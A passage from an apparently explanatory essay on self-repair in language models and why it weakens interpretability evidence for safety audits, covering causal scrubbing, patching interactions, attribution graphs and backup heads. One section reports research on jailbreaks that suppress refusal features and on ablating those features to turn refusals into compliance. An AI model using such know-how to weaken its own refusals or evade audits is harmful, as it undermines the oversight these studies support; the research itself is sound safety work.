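A researcher who relied on resampling would misjudge the second design. Replacing A's output with its output on a random number gives B a +1 or a −1, so B stays inactive and accuracy falls to chance. The researcher might report that disabling A removes the ability, but a developer who then disabled A by setting its output to zero would find the ability intact.

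Causal scrubbing describes the intact network correctly in both designs, including the second, where A produces every answer. A perfect score therefore supports a presence claim, but an absence claim would be false, and so would a removal claim if someone disables A by zeroing its output.

Redwood Research suggests strengthening the test by letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes. This would catch many omissions but not the idle backup, because adding a component whose output never varies does not change the score. A researcher could instead set A to zero and then scrub the altered network, in which B performs A's function. That would find B, but the researcher would have to repeat this for every other removal that might activate a backup.

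### How real explanations have scored

Redwood Research first applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether parentheses are balanced, testing an explanation they had already worked out by other means. Different combinations of the explanation's claims recovered between 72% and 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed version recovered the least. They also tested the standard account of induction on text where induction is likely to help. It recovered 35%, and they raised this to 86% by allowing information to flow along more routes.

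Causal scrubbing results can make an explanation look better than it is. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task includes negative name movers, heads that push the model towards the wrong name. If a hypothesis ignores these heads, the test scrambles their output. This may improve the scrubbed model's performance and hide that the hypothesis also leaves out something helpful.

A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that recovers 86% of performance might be nearly right, or the missing 14% might contain what a safety audit is meant to find. In a later, harsher review, one of the authors described the method's main contribution as negative results, which led Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size.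 The reviewer now prefers to judge research on model internals by its success at practical tasks. A commenter replied that some explanations of toy models had held up well, including one of how a small network does modular arithmetic.

This history is a problem for the view that causal scrubbing can manage self-repair. The reviewer still considers the score by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But if good explanations of large models don't exist, a good test can only reject the explanations researchers propose.

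### Pure effects and interactions

Even a single patch measures more than it seems to. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analysed the usual form of activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and patches in one component's value from another ("corrupted") prompt. They compared it with the reverse, which puts the component's clean value into a run on the corrupted prompt. Writing *Y* for the logit margin:

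measured effect = *Y*(clean prompt) − *Y*(clean prompt, component corrupted)

pure effect = *Y*(corrupted prompt, component clean) − *Y*(corrupted prompt)

Because a component's contribution can depend on what the rest of the model is doing, the two differ by an interaction:

measured effect = pure effect + interaction

They calculated all three for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary-and-John task. The corrupted prompts had the same wording but unrelated names. The clearest case is L9H9, which is head 9 in layer 9 and one of the three name movers. When the rest of the model was processing the wrong names, restoring this head's clean output raised the margin by 2.575. When the rest was processing the right names, corrupting the head lowered the margin by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281:

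0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest measured effect. Another name mover, L9H6, has the second-largest pure effect, at 1.085, but its measured effect ranks 142nd, at −0.473, so corrupting it slightly improves the model's performance. Anyone who searched for this circuit by patching one head at a time and keeping those that helped most would probably have discarded L9H6, one of the circuit's three main components.

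Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that an interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the response of later layers can curve. If later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero. This limit explains why the problem hardly shows up in some studies. For a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the ranking of heads by measured effect correlated with the ranking by pure effect at 0.996. For the Mary-and-John task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

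It also casts doubt on a popular benchmark. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because the correct circuit is already known. In 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was practically zero, so a method that does well on them may never have been tested on anything like self-repair.

### Why removing the interactions doesn't help

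Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that measuring only pure effects, to exclude interactions, causes other errors. Nine heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred before or help to pass that information on. All nine are among the top 26 by measured effect, but only one, L5H5, is among the top 26 by pure effect. Its measured effect is 1.082 and its pure effect is 0.020. Its output is useful only when later heads are processing a prompt with a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts have no repeated names. Ranking by pure effects therefore finds the name movers but misses most of the heads that signal which name to avoid.

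Choosing more similar prompts has the same drawback. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, interactions shrink and the two rankings nearly agree. But both prompts now contain a repeated name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads drop out of the top 26.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend keeping interactions as a diagnostic. In this circuit, a head with a large pure effect and a negative interaction tends to be one whose work other heads can do. A head with a pure effect near zero and a positive interaction matters only when certain other heads are active. In a safety case, a developer who plans to disable a component could report its interaction along with its measured effect, and treat a large negative interaction as a warning that backups may exist.

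The diagnostic has limits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check what the signs meant because Wang and colleagues had already ablated whole groups of heads in this circuit. A head's interaction also combines its relationships with everything else in the model, so it can't identify which heads would compensate for a missing name mover. Some of the known backup heads also don't fit the expected pattern.

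Groups of components also interact. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the circuit's 26 heads together by patching in their values from the corrupted prompts, the margin fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating just the circuit for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

The other 118 heads account for the difference. They help while the circuit is intact, and ablating them alone lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the margin by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The separate losses add up to 6.19, and the cross-interaction reduces this to the observed fall of 3.68, apart from rounding.

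This is nearly the reverse of self-repair, since the rest of the network makes the damage worse. A large drop after an ablation can therefore exaggerate how much of a behaviour the circuit was responsible for. Part of the drop came from other heads malfunctioning without the circuit, and disabling those heads restores some of the performance.

The full accounting has one interaction term for every group of two or more components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to control for all of them, and that this is infeasible for current models. The mathematics behind the view that self-repair is manageable therefore includes the combinatorial problem that pessimists rely on. Supporters of this view can reply that most of these terms may be too small to matter, but they would have to show this empirically for each model and behaviour.

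### Whether a passing test picks out one mechanism

Even if all these tests worked as intended, a circuit that passed them might be one of many that would pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With three components, a hypothesis that lists any one of the three possible pairs gets a perfect score, because two votes settle the result whatever the third component does. If a developer disabled one pair, the remaining component would decide the vote alone and the behaviour would continue. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that path patching measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, and they warn against reading it as a test of completeness.

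Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six circuits from the literature, including a test of whether each circuit is minimal. Two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* They ran four automated search methods 30 times each on 14 tasks and kept all circuits for a task the same size. Ten of the tasks used small models that other researchers had built to contain a known mechanism. In six of these, the 30 runs of one method, EAP-IG, produced 30 different circuits, which on average matched the model's answers on nearly 100% of new prompts. The known mechanism sometimes did slightly worse. In one model it matched 97.78%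 of the answers, so a researcher choosing by performance would have preferred a typical circuit from the search to the true mechanism.

Thirty circuits may not be thirty separate mechanisms, because they may share most of their important connections, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits that copy words. But the test gives no reason to prefer any one of them, and an auditor who received only one wouldn't know what the others contained.

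Geng and colleagues also asked whether the usual faithfulness score at least identifies the better of two circuits. They scored each circuit by how closely its probabilities matched the model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. For circuits found by the four methods in ordinary pretrained models, the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

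When Geng and colleagues used resampling, these mistakes were mostly minor. On average, the preferred circuit matched the model's answers one or two percentage points less often. Some disagreement is also expected, because matching probabilities and matching top answers are different goals. With zero ablation, the mistakes could be serious. For one search method, the wrongly preferred circuits were almost 12 points worse on average.

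Geng and colleagues argue that a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the way researchers isolate it. Replacing the signals from outside the circuit gives its components inputs that they would never get in normal use. To check this explanation, the team took 100 cases in which the worse circuit persistently scored better and restored some of the original outside signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so some successes might have been luck, but to count as a success, a set also had to work on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

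This supports one part of the view that self-repair can be managed, because the researchers traced an error in the test to particular signals and corrected it. But they could recognise the error only because they had a better circuit for comparison, which an auditor with a single high-scoring circuit would lack. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should record both the components that carry out the task and the outside signals on which the circuit depends. This would make it easier to predict when a circuit will stop working, but the record would still describe only one of the circuits that pass the test.

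## How attribution graphs take self-repair into account

Ablation and patching change the model, and researchers then have to work out how the rest of it responded. An attribution graph instead describes an unaltered run on a single prompt, showing which features influenced which others and the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, mostly using a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

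### How researchers build a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph from features instead of neurons, in six steps:

1. Train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output with only a few features active at a time. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
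2. Substitute the transcoder for all the model's MLPs. The result is the replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
3. Run the original model on the prompt of interest. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add the difference back as a fixed error term.
4. Freeze two things at their values from that run: the attention patterns, which set how much each head takes from each earlier position, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.
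5. Calculate how much each input token, active feature and error term contributed to every later active feature and to the answer's logit.
6. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

After step 4, the altered replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this one prompt, and its features influence each other linearly. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is therefore a simple product:

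edge = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total exceeds a threshold. Researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other route skipped the state. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

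### How much of the computation a graph covers

Without the error terms, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. Using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

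An error term has no inputs and no interpretation, so any influence that passes through one is unexplained. Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens that reaches the answer without passing through any error term. The completeness score also counts partly explained paths, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than an error term. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness.

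Coverage can be much worse on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Even on more ordinary prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time.

Later tools have reached higher scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a budget of active features instead of giving each layer a fixed number. At 360 active features per token, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same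 token as the original 98.7% of the time on a narrow set of prompts about AI agents' memory. The models and prompts differ too much for these figures to show how far the method has improved since 2025.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that reads images, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs to explain the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds transcoders for an image generator. Replacing all the relevant MLPs with transcoders at once preserved the pictures' composition but changed fine details.

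### Two active paths and an idle backup

Attribution graphs seem to avoid self-repair altogether, because building one doesn't remove anything from the model, so later components have nothing to repair. If two redundant routes are both active, as in the Dallas example, the graph includes both and gives the size of each. Ablating either one might show only a small drop, making it look unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model's output doesn't strictly depend on it.

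Edges can also be negative. On a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to basketball promoted "basketball" and had negative edges to "football". A graph lists helpful and harmful contributions separately if the features involved are active, whereas a total effect gives only the net result.

A small invented graph shows what happens when one isn't. Suppose that a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and sends signals to three other features. Each of these has an activation equal to its total input, or zero if the total is negative:

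- The Texas feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3, so its activation is 3.
- The shortcut feature receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its activation is 1.
- The backup feature receives 2 × 1 = 2 from Dallas and 3 × (−1) = −3 from Texas. The total is −1, so it is inactive.

Each of the three adds its activation to the logit for "Austin", which is therefore 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The graph has an edge of 3 from Texas to the answer and an edge of 1 from the shortcut. The backup contributes zero, so the graph has no node for it. The standard software, the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, likewise calculates effects only for input tokens, error terms and features with non-zero activations.

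Someone who used this graph to predict the effects of ablation would get the following results.

| Features set to zero | Logit predicted from the graph | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 3 |
| Texas | 1 | 3 |
| Texas and shortcut | 0 | 2 |

Without the Texas feature, nothing suppresses the backup, so its activation rises to 2 and makes up for two thirds of the loss. The graph would still get perfect replacement and completeness scores because it has no error terms. Those scores measure how well a graph covers the influences active on the prompt. A graph that scores well is good evidence for a presence claim, but it can't support a claim that the model has no other route to the answer.

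Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a standard graph leaves them out. The team found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which activated them. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a similar problem in vision networks. When a neuron responded to the absence of something, attribution revealed strong inhibition only after the researchers added the missing thing to the input.

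Comparing prompts works if some prompt activates the hidden feature. A true backup might stay inactive on every ordinary prompt and become active only after damage. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would find the backup in the invented graph. But this search would involve ablating features, which the graph was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also miss any backup suppressed by two features if either could suppress it alone.

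### What frozen attention leaves out

Step 4 simplifies the mathematics by treating attention patterns as fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but omit a feature's influence on where heads attend.

This can remove the interesting part of an explanation. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features on the letter "B" but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

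It is also a serious gap for self-repair, because the standard example consists of attention heads, which have no nodes in the graphs. A head's output appears only as part of the edges between other nodes, so if a backup name mover took over from a primary one, the change would be hidden in the edge weights. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by redirecting the attention of other heads, which step 4 freezes.

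One remedy is to simplify the model's attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that its heads read from fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. This makes the retrained model easier to explain, but an auditor would still have to show that the same explanation holds for the original.

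Freezing the scaling factors also hides the repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to rescaling, because a graph with a fixed scale can't represent it.

### Whether the replacement model works in the same way

A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of MLPs, but it could compute that output differently than they do. Ameisen and colleagues call this problem mechanistic faithfulness and give an example from their own graphs. To complete the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement built from separate transcoders for each layer used a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that activated one another over several layers. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with a few early features. If the original model does repeat the signal across layers, its later layers might restore a weakened Copenhagen signal, and the simpler graph would not show this.

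Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for parts that correspond to something in the original MLP. They found that many features closely matched a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that describes how the MLP's outputs change when its inputs change slightly.

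Shabalin and Piotrowski then built an alternative replacement model from the most active neurons in each layer, with a small trained correction. It predicted the original model's output probabilities better than the transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. But graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from one of the two kinds of transcoder tested. Someone who chose a method by its replacement score might therefore choose the one that predicts the original model's behaviour less well.

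A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, discusses a possible fix, which is penalizing a transcoder during training when its derivatives differ from the original's. This should make small interventions more predictable but would not necessarily capture an inactive backup. In the invented graph, the backup stays inactive until the Texas feature's activation falls from 3 to below 2, so a transcoder that lacked the backup would still match every derivative on the original run.

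### Checking a graph by intervention

Because of these doubts, a graph on its own is only a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the graph becomes a finding when researchers test it by intervention. The features belong to the transcoder, but researchers observe the effect in the original model's output, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder. Self-repair can also occur in the original model during the test.

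Ameisen and colleagues limit that chance by keeping attention patterns fixed during the test, so heads can't respond by attending elsewhere. Up to a chosen layer, they also fix the MLP outputs at values calculated in advance, so only later MLPs can compensate. This is a cleaner test of a particular edge, but a poor guide to what would happen if a developer disabled the same features in a working model, where everything could respond. Some of the graph's predictions also come true automatically, because up to the chosen layer the intervention and the graph use the same linear weights.

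The team warned that inactive components might "engage in self-correction" and reduce the effects of ablation. They then tested how well graphs predict those effects by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the actual ablation. This suggests that self-correction doesn't usually invalidate the graph's predictions, at least while attention is frozen. It doesn't show that self-correction is rare among the features that matter most to a safety claim.

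Predictions become less accurate further downstream. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the frozen scaling factors partly cause this.

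They also found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they pushed activations below zero, to values the features never take naturally. They think the main reason is that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Self-repair could also make zeroing insufficient, and more negative values would not always overcome it. For example, setting the invented Texas feature to −3 would raise the backup to 5 and leave the logit at 3, the same as when Texas is zero.

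A change in the output after an intervention is weak evidence that a graph is right. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared ablating labelled features with ablating random features from the same layers. In three of four subject areas, the random sets suppressed the original answer at a rate within 25 percentage points of the labelled ones. Making the model give a specific new answer, such as "Sacramento", is a more demanding test. Interventions can also fail. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, ablated features picked out by their graphs in four successful attacks and stopped none of them.

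Even a successful intervention may leave the mechanism unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", are active before it starts the second line. Altering these features changed the line's last word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the experiment on smaller open models and found a similar pattern of effects, but not the features for planned words. It concludes that reproducing the pattern of effects is not the same as identifying the circuit.

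### Scoring features by what they could do

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed a way to find important features that a graph would miss. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied features that help a model refuse harmful requests. They suspected that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, work by suppressing these features. Their score, counterfactual activation potential, is a product:

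potential = drive × suppression × safety criticality

Drive is how strongly the residual stream points along the direction that activates the feature. Suppression is the total strength of the negative edges from active features. Both are averages over refused prompts, expressed as standard deviations above or below the mean for the features under study. Safety criticality is the share of refused harmful prompts on which the model complies after researchers set the feature to zero.

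Swain and Dutta tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 86,157 prompts, and another language model judged the responses. For each model, they selected 50 features that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. They ablated each feature on refused prompts where it was active. Depending on the model, between 78% and 100% of the features turned at least one refusal into compliance when ablated. Ablating one feature in Gemma-3-4B did so in 82.5% of trials.

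Next, they used an automated attack that rewrites a refused request, for example as fiction, until the model complies. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active, while the suppression acting on them rose to between 1.9 and 3.3 times its original level. The average activation of one of these features fell from 51.7 to 20.9.

To test whether suppression was the cause, the team kept the prompt the same and multiplied the activations of the suppressing features by eight. The safety features lost 42% of their activation on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Doing the same to random active features from the same layers reduced the safety features' activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. This is good evidence that negative edges identify causes of a feature's inactivity, at least among the features tested.

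It addresses only part of the objection about inactive features. In Qwen3-8B, the team started with the 35,831 features, out of about 5.9 million, that it had recorded as active on at least one prompt. It kept the 3,015 that were active on ten or more refused prompts, then narrowed them further. This selection would have excluded any backup that becomes active only after an ablation. Many of the weakened features also remained active after the jailbreak, so an ordinary graph could still have included them.

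The score also has problems. Swain and Dutta calculate drive from the residual stream after earlier suppressors have written to it, and they count a feature as suppressed only if its drive is positive. A feature that others suppress strongly enough would therefore not count. In the invented graph, for example, the backup's drive would be 2 − 3 = −1. They also intend the score to be high only when all three factors are high, but two negative factors multiply to a positive number. Of the ten Gemma-3-4B features that they compared before and after a jailbreak, the highest-scoring one had below-average drive and suppression.

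Safety criticality is also measured by ablation, so self-repair can lower the score. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a specialized feature for requests to disclose confidential information changed 85% of refusals. Ablating a broad feature that covered nearly every kind of harm changed only 49%, which Swain and Dutta attribute to other features covering the same categories. The score may therefore be too low for the features that others can best replace.

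Restoring a suppressed feature usually did not undo a jailbreak either. The team returned individual features in Gemma-2-2B to their original activations in 182 cases, and the model refused again in only 27. They conclude that refusal depends on many features at once.

The edge weights could support a more direct search for backups. A developer who plans to remove a component could subtract its contribution from each inactive feature's input and check whether the result exceeds the threshold. For the invented backup, this gives −1 − (−3) = 2, which correctly predicts that it will become active. The calculation needs no ablation, but it would find only backups that are in the transcoder's dictionary and that the removed component directly suppresses.

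## Whether backups switch on after a removal or were already at work

The invented backup for "Austin" was predictable because the strength of its link to the Texas feature was known. Whether real backups are as predictable depends on how self-repair works. If a later component already responds to an earlier one in the intact model, researchers can change the earlier one slightly, measure the response, and estimate the effect of removing it fully. If the later component is completely idle until something fails, they may have no response to measure.

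Gong and colleagues proved that an idle backup can escape notice. In a simplified version of their example, a model's output is

output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

where *q* is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and *b* is the backup's activation, which is always 1. While *q* is 1, the second term is zero whatever the value of *b*, so ablating the backup changes nothing. A component that doesn't appear in the formula at all would give the same result. Once *q* is 0, the backup supplies the whole output. Measuring one component at a time in the intact model therefore can't distinguish this backup from an irrelevant component.

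Slightly weakening the primary component would expose this backup, though. If a researcher weakens the primary by a tenth, *q* is 0.9, and ablating the backup now lowers the output by 0.1. A backup with a threshold is harder to find, because it doesn't respond to slight damage. The one for "Austin" would stay inactive even if a researcher weakened the Texas feature by a quarter. It therefore matters a great deal to an auditor whether real backups respond to slight damage or only to severe damage.

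### Repair from rescaling

The simplest mechanism is the rescaling step before the output, which doesn't involve a backup. In this step, known as LayerNorm, the model divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to its size. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor, *S′*, and magnifies everything that is left. For a head that affects the output only directly, Rushing and Nanda derived the result:

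change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of it.

The total shrinks because a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the sum. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the scaling factor fell on 91% of the tokens they examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They also ablated a head in that model's last layer, where no later component could respond. Zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the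 head had been helping.

Their estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30% of self-repair is rough. They calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect, limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, but elsewhere describe it as a share of the repair. The two would be the same only if the repair were complete. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

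Rescaling doesn't explain the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers but kept every scaling factor at its original value, the backups' importance still grew about 81% as much as usual.

### Components that stop opposing the answer

Some later components work against the model's current prediction. Suppose an early component adds *x* to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.7*x*, leaving a net contribution of 0.3*x*. If a researcher ablates the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The lost direct effect was *x*, so the standard formula gives a self-repair of 0.7*x*, even though no backup has switched on.

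Rushing and Nanda found neurons in several models that lower the score of the right answer, but lower it less after an ablation. They call these erasure neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and picked out the neuron that did the most repair on each token. On most of these tokens, the neuron behaved this way.

A few such neurons can account for much of the self-repair. On more than 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the final layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so a short list of these neurons compiled on one set of prompts could fail on another.

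Attention heads can play the same role. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends to "love" in the text and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

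In the Mary-and-John task, L10H7 pushes down "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the head has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total change in the direct contributions of all later heads after this ablation.

Copy suppression is useful in an undamaged model because it counteracts overconfident copying. Removing the direct effect of head L10H7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Training could have produced the head because it improves predictions, with self-repair as a by-product. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

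An analysis of the weights showed that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup name movers attend less. Without the name movers, the backups attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The backups look much like the invented one for "Austin" because the primary components hold them back.

Exactly what suppresses the backups is unclear. McDougall and colleagues separated the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of the right name from the rest. That part had little influence on most of the backups, so some other part of the output must control them.

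### Later layers correcting a running guess

The iterative inference hypothesis offers a more general reason to expect self-repair. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer updates it in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to make the same correction, and the earliest one usually makes it and leaves a signal that it has been made. If that head is missing, the error remains and a later head can correct it. A model that worked this way would repair itself even if its training had never rewarded it for coping with damage.

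Rushing and Nanda give preliminary evidence. They multiplied the output of a head in GPT-2 medium by three and added it to the head's own input. The head then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as one would expect if its output included a signal that the job was done. But other heads contributed more, and some did a mixture of both.

The backup name movers also copy names on some ordinary text, without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. But this test has the same effect as zero-ablating everything between the two groups, so it may have put the model in a state that no input would produce.

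The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't fit every part of the model. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to describe as correcting a draft, because they prepare information for particular later heads. The hypothesis may fit the last stages of a calculation, where several heads can write the same answer, better than the earlier stages.

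Models can also recover from damage to their inputs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on intact number sequences and found that the models could often continue a sequence after some of its numbers had been deleted or replaced. Garg and Beck treat this as a related but distinct problem, because no component has been disabled. The result still shows that a network can learn to tolerate missing information without being trained on it. In their models, and in the larger language models they tested, the output changed almost linearly when the internal state was close to its undamaged value. On the examples where recovery failed, a linear prediction was about eight times less accurate under the full corruption. Behaviour under slight damage may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under severe damage, at least for this kind of recovery.

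### Which mechanisms could be side effects of ablation

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in models, but the size of the rescaling effect made them suspect that other cases of self-repair might be accidental too. Rescaling is the clearest candidate for accidental repair, especially with zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most.

Unlike the backups, erasure and copy suppression operate on ordinary text. An unusual replacement value could exaggerate how much less these components oppose the prediction after a removal, but it doesn't cause them to oppose it in the first place. The best way to check the backups is to use milder interventions that keep activations within their normal range and see whether the backups still respond.

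### The dose law

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, makes the strongest case that compensation is already present in the intact model. An ordinary ablation compares the model only with and without a component, and in that comparison a backup that switches on suddenly can look the same as one that responds in proportion to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the amount of damage.

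The team tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on classifying the statements in its true-and-false pairs. In each model, it identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the model's verdict. Switching these neurons to the values they had on the other statement in the pair reduced the model's total margin by 53% to 57%.

The dose, *λ*, describes how much of the original signal remains in the core. If a researcher sets a core neuron to the value *v*, the dose is

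*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of +1, setting it to 3 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −1.5, so it does more than remove the signal for "true". It pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

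To find later parts of the model that might respond, Ahmad and colleagues next searched the weights for neurons and similar units that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". They found 81 candidates that the core could influence. For each candidate, they held the core at a chosen dose and measured how much the margin fell when they replaced the candidate's activation with its value on the partner statement. They call this fall *E*. The candidate supports the verdict if *E* is positive and opposes it if *E* is negative.

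For doses between −1 and +1, they found that *E* roughly follows a straight line:

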